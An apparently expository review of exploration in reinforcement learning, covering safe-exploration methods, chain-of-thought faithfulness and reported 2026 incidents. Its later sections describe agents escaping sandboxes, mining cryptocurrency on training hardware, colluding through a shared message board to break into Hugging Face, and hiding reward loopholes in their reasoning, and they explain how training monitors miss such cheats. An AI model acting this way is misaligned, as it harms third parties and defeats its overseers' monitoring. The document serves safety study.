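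The supposedly exploratory agent may have explored much less than the other one. If both exploration rates changed at every step, its rate fell to 1% after 88 steps, while the other agent's rose to 90% after 180. The runs lasted at least 6,000 steps, so for nearly all of the training the first agent would have hardly explored and the second would have acted almost entirely at random.

The records were more convincing as a way to find faults. Replaying surprising experiences more often, a common technique, made learning less stable on the two largest networks and lowered the final reward. The reward curve showed only that something was wrong, but persistently large prediction errors on the 100-machine network suggested that the replay was the cause. Goel and colleagues have not yet tested the method with security practitioners.

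*Explain to Gain* (Quintana-Amate, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) uses explanations to control exploration. The agent calculates measures of its own behaviour during training, and these adjust settings such as the weight of the entropy bonus. A member of the team at Airbus describes two of the measures in an article for the IET, a professional body for engineers. One is how far events differ from what the agent expected. The other is the gap between its best and worst options, which is almost the same quantity as the weight used in distillation.

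The team tested the method on pole balancing and a simple taxi game. The best versions learned faster and more consistently than agents with a fixed schedule, but some combinations of measures didn't help, and the agent sometimes reacted too quickly. In the pole-balancing runs, exploration came in waves, increasing when a situation was surprising or risky. That would be dangerous for a real robot beside a flight of steps. An engineer can use these measures to see when the agent is uncertain, but the team reported gains in performance, not in how well people understood the final policy.

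### Whether a model's written reasoning is true

A language model's chain of thought looks like an explanation of its answer. To test whether it is accurate, researchers change something in the prompt, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the change appears in the reasoning.

Miles Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that chains of thought can misreport what drives an answer. In one test, the correct option in every worked example was A. Models then chose A more often on new questions, but gave other reasons for it. When Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes, the answer often stayed the same. Chang and Chang (2026), in *TRACE*, summarise these results and conclude that the reasoning is often written after the fact. But an unchanged answer shows only that the model didn't need the text. The reasoning could still be correct, just as someone who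 already knows that 7 × 8 is 56 can give a correct derivation.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and co-workers at Anthropic gave models trained to reason questions that included hints about the answer, and examined the cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. When the researchers trained a model by rewarding only correct answers, it mentioned hints more often at first, but the improvement soon levelled off.

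In another experiment, models trained on tasks with a loophole in the reward. They learned to use the loophole on more than 99% of the problems, but in most of the tasks their reasoning mentioned it less than 2% of the time. The reward was the same whether or not they mentioned it, so training did not favour honest reasoning. This is good evidence that rewarding outcomes is not enough to make explanations faithful. The experiment did not vary exploration, so it provides little evidence about exploration's effect.

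Tests with planted hints may exaggerate how often written reasoning is unfaithful in ordinary use. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and co-workers asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one thing is larger than another and whether it is smaller. Some models gave the same answer to both and justified each one. The rate of such unfaithful reasoning was estimated at 13% for GPT-4o-mini, an ordinary chat model, and 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1. The models differ in many ways, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that reinforcement learning generally makes written reasoning less faithful.

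### Whether the reasoning stays readable

DeepSeek reported that rewarding DeepSeek-R1 for keeping to one language slightly lowered its performance, so the mixed languages in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning may have helped a little.

Arun Jose compared 14 reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025). Most of them, apart from the Claude models, sometimes wrote reasoning that was hard to read and then gave a clear final answer. Their reasoning was less legible on harder questions. When Jose let models use only the legible parts of their reasoning, accuracy fell by 53%, which suggests the illegible parts may have helped. But over repeated attempts at the same questions, less legible reasoning did not lead to correct answers more often. Some of the illegible text may simply be left over from training.

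Training on outcomes could leave such text behind even if it contributes nothing, because GRPO credits every token in a successful answer equally. A higher sampling temperature would produce more stray words, and a weaker KL penalty would let them build up. Exploration could plausibly make reasoning less readable in this way, but these studies can't confirm it because they compare finished models whose training differed in many respects. Capable reasoning models can remain readable, as the Claude models did.

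### The likelier cause of each difficulty

Exploration is the most likely cause when a solution is puzzling because it breaks human convention. Even then, whether the agent starts from human examples seems to matter more than how widely it searches. AlphaZero had no human examples, and its ideas were unfamiliar enough that Schut and co-workers could look for concepts missing from human play. Its strength must also have contributed, since a weak program's odd moves are just mistakes. This kind of difficulty is the easiest to overcome, because people can study the solution and learn from it.

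When a policy's inner workings are hard to understand, the network and the size of the task are probably more to blame than exploration. A network is opaque even if the agent explored very little, and Kohler and colleagues' distilled copies performed worst where the state had many dimensions. Exploration could still contribute indirectly by helping an agent find a more complicated strategy. To detect this effect, researchers would have to distil equally successful agents that had explored to different degrees and compare the size of the copies.

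When an explanation is readable but false, the most likely cause is the training objective. A model rewarded only for its answer can omit what influenced it, and the experiments with loopholes show how much it can leave out. Outcome rewards can't be the only cause, though, because Turpin and co-workers found misleading explanations in models that predate this kind of training. Those models had learned largely by imitating human text, in which a plausible reason usually follows a question, whether or not it is the real one.

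## Methods for limiting exploration, and how well they have been tested

Designers can restrict what a network tries even when they can't tell why it acts as it does. Most methods for doing this come from robotics, where a bad trial can break a machine or injure someone. Researchers use the term "safe exploration" for learning by trial while keeping harmful trials below a stated limit.

Preventing harm during training and producing a safe final policy are separate goals, and meeting one doesn't guarantee the other. A delivery robot that drives into the canal three times and then learns to avoid it has done damage in training, but its final policy may be safe. A robot that trains only in a simulator damages nothing while it learns, but it may drive into the real canal once deployed. Most methods also require someone to list the harms in advance. A rule against entering the water won't stop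 the robot from parking behind the clinic's wall and collecting its 30 points.

### Constrained learning

Constrained reinforcement learning gives the agent a cost signal as well as a reward. The cost might be 1 for every second the robot spends too close to a pedestrian. Training then aims to

maximise expected return, subject to expected total cost ≤ d,

where d is a limit that the designer chooses. A common approach turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier:

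1. Run the current policy for some episodes and measure the average cost C.
2. Train the policy to maximise reward minus λ times cost.
3. Change the weight to λ + η(C − d), or to zero if that is negative, where η is a step size.
4. Repeat with the new weight.

If the limit is 25, the measured cost is 40 and the step size is 0.01, the weight rises by 0.01 × (40 − 25) = 0.15.

Suppose the robot's cost is 40 because it uses a crowded shortcut. The shortcut adds 13 points of reward and 20 points of cost, so it is worth taking while the weight λ is below 13/20 = 0.65. The weight starts at zero and passes 0.65 after five updates, and the robot breaks the limit throughout. Once the robot stops using the shortcut, its cost falls to 20 and the weight drops by 0.05 per update. Three updates later the weight is 0.60, and the shortcut is worth taking again.

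If training always found the best policy for the current weight, the average cost would settle around the limit. Training a neural network does not guarantee this. The limit also applies only to the average, so a policy with a cost of zero on nine trips and 250 on the tenth meets the limit, because its average cost is 25.

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compared PPO, a standard training algorithm that ignores cost, with seven methods that take it into account. The eight simulated tasks, which included pushing a block past hazards and walking below a speed limit, each had three levels of difficulty. Each run lasted 500 million steps, with a cost limit of 25 per episode. The table shows how often the final policies met this limit for six of the eight algorithms. The last column counts how many times, out of 24 combinations of task and difficulty, a method earned the highest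 reward of all those that met the limit.

| Method | Safe, level 1 | Safe, level 2 | Safe, level 3 | Best safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ignores cost | 25% | 12% | 0% | 2 |
| PPOCost, fixed penalty | 88% | 38% | 25% | 1 |
| PPOLag, multiplier as above | 88% | 100% | 100% | 2 |
| PPOPID, multiplier with damping | 100% | 50% | 88% | 1 |
| P3O, penalty that grows after violations | 62% | 75% | 75% | 8 |
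| FOCOPS, limits each policy update | 75% | 88% | 88% | 6 |

The plain multiplier was the most reliable at the harder levels but rarely earned the most reward. P3O most often earned the highest reward within the safety limit, but it exceeded that limit in almost 30% of cases.

Constrained learning limits the final policy's average cost when training succeeds, but it permits harm during training. Tomilin and colleagues tracked violations during training for the last four methods in the table. On a task where a simulated humanoid had to walk below a speed limit, all four methods met the cost limit by the end, but all except FOCOPS broke it during training. P3O's excess, averaged over the whole run, was larger than the limit itself, which was 25. On two navigation tasks, every method went noticeably over the limit, since an agent has to find out which behaviour is unsafe before it can avoid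 it.

How much a limit reduces discovery depends on how tight it is. Lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced the plain multiplier's reward by much more than raising it to 35 increased it. But a constraint does not always reduce performance much. In one navigation episode, an agent that steered around most hazards reached 31 goals, compared with 33 for an agent that drove straight through them.

### Shielding

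A shield is a filter between the agent and its environment that removes unsafe actions before the agent can take them. In outline, the software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works like this:

1. Build a mathematical model of the environment, with the possible results of each action and their probabilities.
2. Before training starts, calculate how likely each action in each state is to end in a violation.
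3. At every step of training, hide the actions that exceed a chosen risk threshold.

Suppose the robot is near a flight of steps, the threshold is 5%, and the robot's three options carry risks of 0.5%, 3% and 12%. The shield removes the 12% option and lets the agent choose between the other two. If the model is correct, the shield limits harm during training, and it also limits the final policy while it stays in place. If the shield replaces bad actions with good ones without any signal to the agent, the agent may never learn what was wrong with the bad ones, so removing the shield after training can be dangerous.

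Many shields count only the risk ahead, not the risks the agent has already taken. Five independent risks of 5% together give a 23% chance of at least one accident. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by giving the agent a risk budget for the whole task. Suppose the budget allows at most a 5% chance of failure on a trip. One path has a 20% chance of leading to an icy bridge, and crossing the bridge carries a 25% risk of failure. The path's total risk is therefore 5%, so the shield allows it but leaves no room for other risks.

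They also provide a method for when designers don't know the probabilities, which is usually the case. It estimates a range for each probability from sampled data and assumes the worst value in the range. If the chance of reaching the bridge could be as high as 40%, the worst-case risk is 10%, and the shield blocks the path until more data narrows the range. They prove that the shield allows all the policies that are safe in the worst case, and no others. The guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence, but it requires samples from earlier runs or a simulator. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues show in experiments that shields based on a single best estimate of each probability can break the safety limit.

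In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) instead let the agent gather the data while it learns. They give the shield the possible results of each action but not their probabilities, and recompute the shield after every 1,000 episodes. In one of their tasks, an agent earns points for visiting checkpoints near a gravity well, with later checkpoints being more dangerous. The table gives averages over 100 repetitions. "Lookahead" is the number of future steps over which the shield calculates risk.

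| Shield | Reward | Episodes ending unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| True probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Learned, lookahead 6 | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| Learned, lookahead 25 | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| Learned, lookahead 50 | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| Learned, lookahead 100 | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| Learned, lookahead 200 | 1.24 | 1.5% |

With a lookahead of 100, the learned shield was about as safe as the one with the true probabilities but earned less than half the reward. Most of that loss comes from a lack of data, because a cautious shield treats an action with little data like one known to be risky. The agent can't show that a blocked route is safe without trying it, so Brorholt and colleagues let it choose from all actions, including blocked ones, on the 5% of steps when it explores at random. They accept some unsafe trials so that the shield can become less restrictive.

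In another of their tasks, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one where the danger comes later. Shields that looked up to 75 steps ahead allowed the dangerous road, and 40.1% of episodes ended unsafely. Looking 100 steps ahead covered the whole road and cut unsafe episodes to zero, but the reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12. Caution can also keep an agent away from safer options. In an aircraft task, the shield kept the agent on an imperfect route because there was more data about it, although a safer route may have existed elsewhere.

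Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) directly compared a shield with a multiplier in *Learning When to Act*. They trained agents to balance a simulated pendulum, a pole on a cart and a small drone, and to go as long as possible between control updates. Before each action, the shield predicts the next state, and a conventional controller takes over if the prediction breaks a limit. The multiplier method instead applied a penalty to the same prediction. The agents had no serious violations with the shield. With the multiplier, the drone's policy had a violation rate of 35.4% in its best saved version and 59.35% in its final version.

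The shield also helped the agents learn to wait longer between updates, because an agent can try longer intervals when the shield reliably keeps the system safe. Without it, the average interval fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on the pendulum, and it fell on the other two systems as well. The shield isn't always better, though. On a more complex drone, a multiplier combined with a different learning algorithm also produced no violations, and its intervals were slightly longer than the shield's.

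The proof behind this shield covers only a simplified model near the balance point, where the backup controller never increases an overall measure of distance from balance. It doesn't prove that the angle itself always stays within its limit, and it doesn't apply to the complex drone.

### Safe Bayesian optimisation

Some learning problems involve only a few numbers, such as how fast a robot should take corners or how strongly it should correct its steering. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the trials so far and uses it to choose the next one. The safe version adds a restriction, which SafeOpt, the best-known algorithm, applies in roughly this way:

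1. Start from at least one setting that is known to be safe.
2. Use the results so far to calculate an estimate and an uncertainty for every untried setting.
3. Mark a setting as safe only if its pessimistic estimate, the estimate minus a multiple of the uncertainty, is acceptable.
4. Among the safe settings, try one that might be the best or one that might enlarge the safe set.
5. Add the result and repeat.

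Suppose the robot clears a wall by 30 cm when it takes a corner at 1.0 metre per second, and the designer knows that the gap shrinks by at most 100 cm for each extra metre per second. The robot may try 1.2 metres per second, where the gap must be at least 10 cm, but not yet 1.4, where the gap could be −10 cm and the robot would hit the wall. If the trial at 1.2 leaves a gap of 24 cm, the gap at 1.4 must be at least 4 cm, so the robot may now try that speed too.

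If the gap could shrink by 200 cm for each extra metre per second, the trial at 1.2 might already have hit the wall. The guarantee therefore depends on what the designer assumed. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) describes SafeOpt's guarantee as probabilistic and covering exploration itself, whereas some other methods accept safety violations while they search. The guarantee also covers the final setting, because the algorithm chooses only among settings it has marked as safe.

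The method has been useful in practice, but its assumptions are hard to check. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) lists uses on quadrotors, rotating drives, a type of pendulum and legged robots. It also cites a 2019 report of safety violations caused by wrong settings in the statistical model. Most algorithms assume that measurement errors are equally large everywhere and rarely extreme. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025) say this is untrue of many relevant applications in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*. They prove a guarantee for other kinds of error, but tested their method on a robot arm only in simulation.

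The search spreads outwards from settings that are known to be safe, so it can miss good settings elsewhere. If the robot is stable below 1.5 metres per second, shakes between 1.5 and 2, and is stable again above 2, basic SafeOpt will never reach the faster range. Some extensions can search separate safe regions. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) replaces the pessimistic estimate with an optimistic one so that the search can jump between regions, but this allows some safety violations.

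SafeOpt also becomes slow when there are many parameters to tune. If each parameter has ten possible values, it has 100 combinations to assess for two parameters and a million for six. A neural network has far too many parameters for this approach.

### A person who can intervene

When nobody can write down a model of the danger, a person can watch the agent and stop it. William Saunders and co-workers tested a version of this on Atari games in *Trial without Error* (2017):

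1. A person watches every action the agent proposes and blocks those that would lead to a catastrophe.
2. The program replaces each blocked action and records the person's decision.
3. A second network learns from these records to predict which actions the person would block.
4. Once its predictions are good enough, the second network takes over, and the person stops watching.

After about four hours of human oversight, the method prevented every catastrophe when they were easy to recognise, and the agent learned as well as before. The method reduced the number of more complex catastrophes but did not eliminate them. The agent also found situations in which the second network failed to block a bad action.

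That last result follows directly from exploration. If the second network misses 1% of dangerous actions and the agent attempts 1,000 of them, about ten get through. If those ten earn reward, training makes them more common, so the agent in effect searches for the filter's mistakes. The same thing can happen with a human overseer, as it did when the robot hand, trained on a person's judgments, learned to look as if it were grasping an object.

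The guarantee depends on the overseer's judgment and speed, and it covers only the trials. The final policy may still attempt the dangerous action once nobody is there to block it. Saunders and co-workers concluded that the method would require too much human labour in more challenging environments. If a dangerous situation arises once in 10,000 steps, each step takes a second to check, and the second network needs 1,000 examples, the person must watch for about 2,800 hours. AI companies face a similar problem when they monitor training runs and decide whether to pause them.

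Intervention costs little in discovery when the overseer recognises danger accurately. An overseer who blocks everything unfamiliar would have stopped Move 37.

### Learning from recorded data

An agent can avoid risky trials altogether by learning only from records of what people or earlier agents did. This is offline reinforcement learning. The difficulty is that the agent may overestimate an action that hardly appears in the records and can't correct the error by trying it. The usual remedy is pessimism:

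1. Collect a fixed set of recorded situations, actions and results.
2. Estimate the return of each action from the records.
3. Subtract a penalty that grows as the number of relevant records shrinks.
4. Choose the policy with the highest remaining estimate.

A simple method subtracts a penalty of c/√N from each route's average return, where N is the number of recorded trips on that route. This is the novelty bonus with its sign reversed. Suppose the records contain 100 trips on the main road, with an average return of 6, and one trip on the canal path, with a return of 12. With c = 3, the main road scores 6 − 0.3 = 5.7 and the canal path scores 12 − 3 = 9, so the robot takes the canal path. With c = 10, the main road scores 5 and the canal path scores 2, so the robot stays on the main road. If the records contained no trips on the canal path, the robot would not take it whatever the value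 of c.

If the penalty is always at least as large as the error in the estimate, the policy's real return will be no worse than its pessimistic score. The designer has to assume that the penalty is this large and that conditions haven't changed since the records were made. Learning from the records causes no new harm, though whoever produced them took the risks. The final policy is safe only to the extent that the records include bad outcomes and the reward penalises them.

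In *Conservative Q-Learning* (2020), Aviral Kumar and co-workers tested a well-known form of pessimism that lowers the estimated value of actions missing from the records. The method often achieved two to five times the final return of earlier offline methods. The higher returns show that pessimism corrects overestimates, but they don't measure how many accidents it prevents.

Pessimism rules out anything far from the records, which would include most of the surprises in the case reports. The agent can still make some discoveries by combining the first half of one recorded trip with the second half of another. Pessimism can also protect a learned reward. The penalty in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) steers a language model towards answers with both high estimated reward and low uncertainty.

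### The KL penalty

Language-model training usually uses a KL penalty to limit how far a policy drifts from the initial policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that designers often build a reward model from samples of the initial policy, so its scores are most accurate for similar answers. The penalty keeps the policy where the scores are reliable, but also limits how much it can learn.

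For one question, let r(y) be the reward of answer y and π_ref(y) its probability under the reference. Training maximises

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

where the second sum is the KL divergence from the reference and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy follows in three steps:

1. Define a candidate, π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) ÷ Z, where Z is the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1.
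2. Take logarithms and rearrange to get r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.
3. Put this into J. The terms in π_ref cancel, which leaves J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π, π\*), where KL(π, π\*) is the divergence of π from the candidate.

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are the same. So π\* is the unique best policy, obtained by multiplying each reference probability by exp(r/β) and then rescaling. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves the same result, with β defined as the inverse of the β used here, and shows that any other policy falls short of π\* by exactly the last term.

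Suppose a hack has a reference probability of one in a million and earns 1 point more than every other answer. Its share under the best policy depends sharply on β:

| β | exp(1/β) | Share of the hack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 2.2% |
| 0.072 | about 1.1 million | 52% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 99.8% |

Moving almost all of the probability to the hack gives a divergence of about log(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8. At β = 0.1, the penalty is 1.38 points, which is more than the hack gains. Halving β to 0.05 reduces the penalty to 0.69 points, which is less than the gain, so the hack goes from a rare accident to the policy's normal behaviour.

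At β = 0.001, the coefficient in *Euston*, the multiplier would be about 10⁴³⁴ if the penalty applied to whole answers as it does here. That would outweigh any realistic reference probability, however small. Such a run can still avoid the hack, because it can't reinforce the hack without first sampling it, and it may stop long before it reaches the best policy. The penalty then contributes little, and the hack is avoided mainly because the run was short or happened not to find it.

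The penalty treats discoveries the same way. A brilliant proof with a reference probability of one in a million and an advantage of 1 point also ends up with a probability of 2.2% at β = 0.1. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* shows formally that the penalty bounds how much the policy changes but not in which direction, because it doesn't depend on correctness. If a hack and an honest solution earn the same reward, the best policy keeps their probabilities in the same ratio as the reference did. This helps when the reference is honest, but not when cheating was already more common.

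A firm cap on the divergence limits hacking when the hack starts out rare. If the hack has a reference probability of one in a million, a cap of 0.1 limits its probability to at most about 1.2%, a cap of 1 to about 9.5%, and a cap of 10 to about 76%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that an answer with a reference probability of exactly zero can never appear. However, a language model assigns almost every text some probability.

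The experimental results are less consistent than the formula suggests. The coefficient made little difference to the loopholes that Liu and colleagues' model found in real regulations, but in another comparison there was more hacking when the penalty was small. In the work of Yue and colleagues, even a light penalty narrowed the range of problems a model could solve, so a designer who adds one can lose solutions without getting much protection.

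The penalty limits the final policy but does little to prevent harm during trials. An agent that can send real emails or delete real files may do damage in a single improbable rollout, and the program applies the penalty only afterwards, when it updates the policy. Deng and colleagues delayed hacking without any such restriction by changing the order of the training problems.

### Training in simulation and testing before use

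The last approach lets the agent explore as wildly as it likes where it can't hurt anyone, then fixes the policy and tests it before use. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, adapted a hazard analysis from conventional engineering for this purpose:

1. List the losses to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them.
2. Train the policy in simulation on the whole task.
3. Divide the task into phases, and test the fixed policy on each phase separately.
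4. Repeat the tests with disturbances such as wind, sensor errors, delays and new obstacles.
5. Set operating limits from the results, or change the training and start again.

They applied it to a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest, after 20 million steps of training. In each test, the drone had to fly around an obstacle, and they ran each condition 20 times.

| Condition | Success rate |
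|---|---|
| One tree, no wind | 100% |
| One tree, wind 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| One tree, wind 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| One tree, wind 9 m/s | 55% |
| One tree, wind 18 m/s | 40% |
| Three trees, no wind | 90% |

The team concluded that the policy was safe to use in winds up to 4.5 metres per second, with obstacles like those in training. They planned further training stages with increasing wind and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. Slides from the previous year, *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)* (2025), reported 55% success in "heavy wind" and 95% after the team added wind to the training. The later paper gives the 55% figure for medium wind and 40% for heavy wind.

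The improvement is large, but the evidence for safety is weak. The paper leaves the results of retraining to future work, and the slides mention only one wind level. The planned changes also included the new penalty, so wind may not account for the whole gain. "Success" is also a lenient measure, because even in calm air some flights passed closer to the tree than the required 0.25 metres.

Twenty runs are also too few to rule out rare failures. A policy that crashes on 14% of flights has about a 5% chance of completing 20 in a row. To show with 95% confidence that the crash rate is below 1 in 1,000, the team would need about 3,000 flights without a crash. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't guaranteed to find every hazard, and that real flights may reveal failures the simulator doesn't reproduce.

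Training an agent in a simulator and then fixing its policy removes almost all physical harm from the trials and barely limits what the agent can discover during training. However, some of its discoveries may be useless outside the simulator, like the box-surfing of the hide-and-seek agents. Discovery also stops once the policy is fixed, so a delivery robot would never find the new bridge. Similarly, a drone limited to light winds would never learn to fly in a storm.

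## What has been observed in real training runs and deployments

Controllers trained by reinforcement learning already run real equipment. Most either explored in a simulator and were then deployed with a fixed policy, like the forest drone, or learned within limits set by operators. Language-model agents often explore by running code on real computers, and in 2026 several reached systems that their developers had tried to keep them out of.

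### Balloons, cooling plants and a fusion reactor

Dharna and colleagues count balloon navigation, data-centre cooling and the control of fusion plasma among the successes of reinforcement learning outside games.

Loon, a sister company of Google, used balloons to provide internet access from the stratosphere. The balloons could steer only by rising or sinking until they met a wind blowing the right way. In 2020, Marc Bellemare and co-workers described a policy that had learned to do this in a simulator, so its worst flights used only computer time. The simulator was built from past weather data, with random variations added to the winds. In a 39-day test on real balloons over the Pacific Ocean, the policy kept them near their target, as it was designed to do, better than Loon's earlier controller did.

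The cooling controller that DeepMind announced for Google's data centres in 2018 learned from the real plant. Every five minutes it predicted how different settings would affect energy use and picked the best one that met the safety limits. It discarded actions whose effects it couldn't predict with confidence, a separate local system checked the rest, and the operators could take back control at any time. DeepMind also accepted smaller savings by keeping the controller to a narrower range of settings than the plant allowed. Even so, the controller surprised an operator by using cold winter weather to produce colder water than usual, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. Anyone who knows how the plant works can explain this behaviour. In 2022, Jerry Luo and co-workers reported savings of about 9% and 13% from live tests at two other sites, where their agent relied heavily on past records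 and had to stay within constraints.

Jonas Degrave and co-workers (2022) trained a policy in a simulator to control the magnetic coils that hold hot plasma away from a fusion reactor's walls. They trained it to avoid conditions that the simulator modelled badly. They then ran the policy, without further training, on an experimental reactor in Lausanne. It held two separate plasmas in the vessel at once, which was a new result but one that the researchers had set as a goal.

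In each case, people could list the main dangers in advance and measure the outcome directly. Wind, water temperature and the shape of a plasma are hard to fake. The main dangers are much harder to list in advance when an agent can write and run any program.

### Two training runs that reached too far

ROME is a language-model agent for tasks such as planning trips and operating software. According to *Let It Flow* (2025), its developers continued its general training on agent data, then trained it on worked examples, and finally used reinforcement learning. During training, it ran code in an environment that they believed was closed. A firewall, rather than the training curves, gave the first warning by flagging unusual traffic from the training servers. The developers matched the alert times with the agent's logs and found that the agent had started the activity itself, in some cases using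 the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency.

Nobody had asked ROME to mine cryptocurrency, and its tasks didn't require it. It is hard to see how mining could have raised the agent's score, so this doesn't look like ordinary reward hacking. Training can still reinforce such behaviour by accident if the algorithm, like GRPO, credits every action in a successful attempt equally. Alternatively, the model may have reproduced something it had learned from text, since mining programs are common online. Either way, the agent took a rare action while sampling with real tools, and a security system designed for other purposes detected it.

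The OpenAI incident of 20 September 2026 is a clearer case of exploration during learning. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that a research model in training got round a restriction on internet access, and OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) adds that an agent had reached a public chatbot while working on a training task.

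An outside chatbot could help an agent answer a hard question, and if it had done so here, training could have reinforced the rule-breaking too. Quick detection limits the immediate damage and gives developers a chance to discard the attempt before an update reinforces it. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going.

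### The July breach was an evaluation

The best-documented incident of 2026 happened in July, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models. It had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. Agents instead left their isolated computers, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its commercial models.

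OpenAI asked two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Its request covered only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, according to METR's introduction, reposted by beSpacific (2026). Greenblatt (2026) summarises their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately shared an improvised message board. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked across the whole test, then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it. METR estimates in its full report that about 700 of them joined the attack.

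The network's parameters don't change during an evaluation, so training can't make a successful trick more probable. These agents could instead spread what they found through the message board. Suppose one agent in 500 can find a particular shortcut. If 1,200 agents work separately, two or three of them will use it. If they share a board, there is a 91% chance that at least one finds it, and then every agent that reads the board can use it. Discovery still depends on the total number of attempts, but one discovery can immediately affect hundreds of agents.

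Task difficulty also mattered. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. Those tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the board. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which cheating becomes the most likely way to succeed when honest solutions are almost impossible. OpenAI also found that agents using an unusually large amount of reasoning were responsible for most of the activity. Longer reasoning is a form of wider search within one attempt. However, this finding doesn't establish that more exploration caused the breach, because agents also reason for longer on hard tasks, and they had more reason to cheat on those.

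Most of the agents had already got the right answer by cheating. They continued because they had read that the scoring program would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the attack on Hugging Face didn't raise the agents' scores.

Training still seems to have played a part. OpenAI reviewed a run that had contributed to the research model and found that agents had increasingly searched for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools. Training then reinforced this behaviour, which OpenAI believes may have carried over to the evaluation. Unauthorised messages between agents also became more common during that run. In its technical report, OpenAI traces the message board to a training task in May, in which an agent needed a file it couldn't reach and left a note asking other agents for it. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to work with other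 agents, and both qualities contributed to the attack.

Exploration during learning may have formed habits that the agents used in July, although the breach wasn't an example of such exploration. But some agents read the board, described the activity as unethical in their reasoning and refused to take part.

### What developers watch, and what they can miss

A training run of 1,000 steps with 3,072 rollouts per step produces about three million rollouts. Reading them all at one minute each would take a person about 51,000 hours, so developers rely on summary figures and automated monitors.

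Entropy is easy to track, and a sudden fall is a sign that the policy is narrowing, but it doesn't show whether the policy is narrowing towards an honest method or a cheat. A new cheat also barely changes the entropy while it is rare. If a model that always solved a task honestly begins to cheat once in a thousand attempts, the entropy of that choice rises only from 0 to 0.008 nats.

Developers can also compare the proxy reward with a held-out measure, a test not used in training. A rising proxy and a falling held-out score are a classic sign of reward hacking, but early hacking may not look like that. If honest successes rise from 60% to 65% of attempts while cheats rise from 0 to 3%, the proxy goes from 60 to 68 and the held-out score from 60 to 65. Both improve, and the only sign of trouble is the three-point gap between them. A held-out measure is itself a proxy, so some cheats will pass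 it too. It also can't reveal behaviour that leaves the task score unchanged, which probably includes ROME's mining and certainly includes the later days of the July attack.

Counting hacks directly avoids some of these problems, but it requires a detector. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 is a hack, and the detector catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 1% of honest attempts. In 100,000 attempts it will flag 90 hacks and 999 honest attempts, so only about one in twelve flagged attempts will be a hack. A threshold can reduce the noise, but it can also delay the warning. SimHack's onset measure, for example, registers only when half of all rollouts hack, which would be far too late for a break-in. Detectors also work best on hacks that someone has seen before. OpenAI found the rising rates in the research model's training only in retrospect, after it had used what it knew about the incident to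 improve its monitors.

Monitors can also examine sequences of actions, because routine steps such as opening a file, making a connection and sending a message may together amount to theft. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a system in which small classifiers check the network's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. These examine the agent's tool use, the order of events and whatever reasoning is available. The system adds an estimated 20% to the computation needed for the activity it covers. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, though a program can copy data in seconds.

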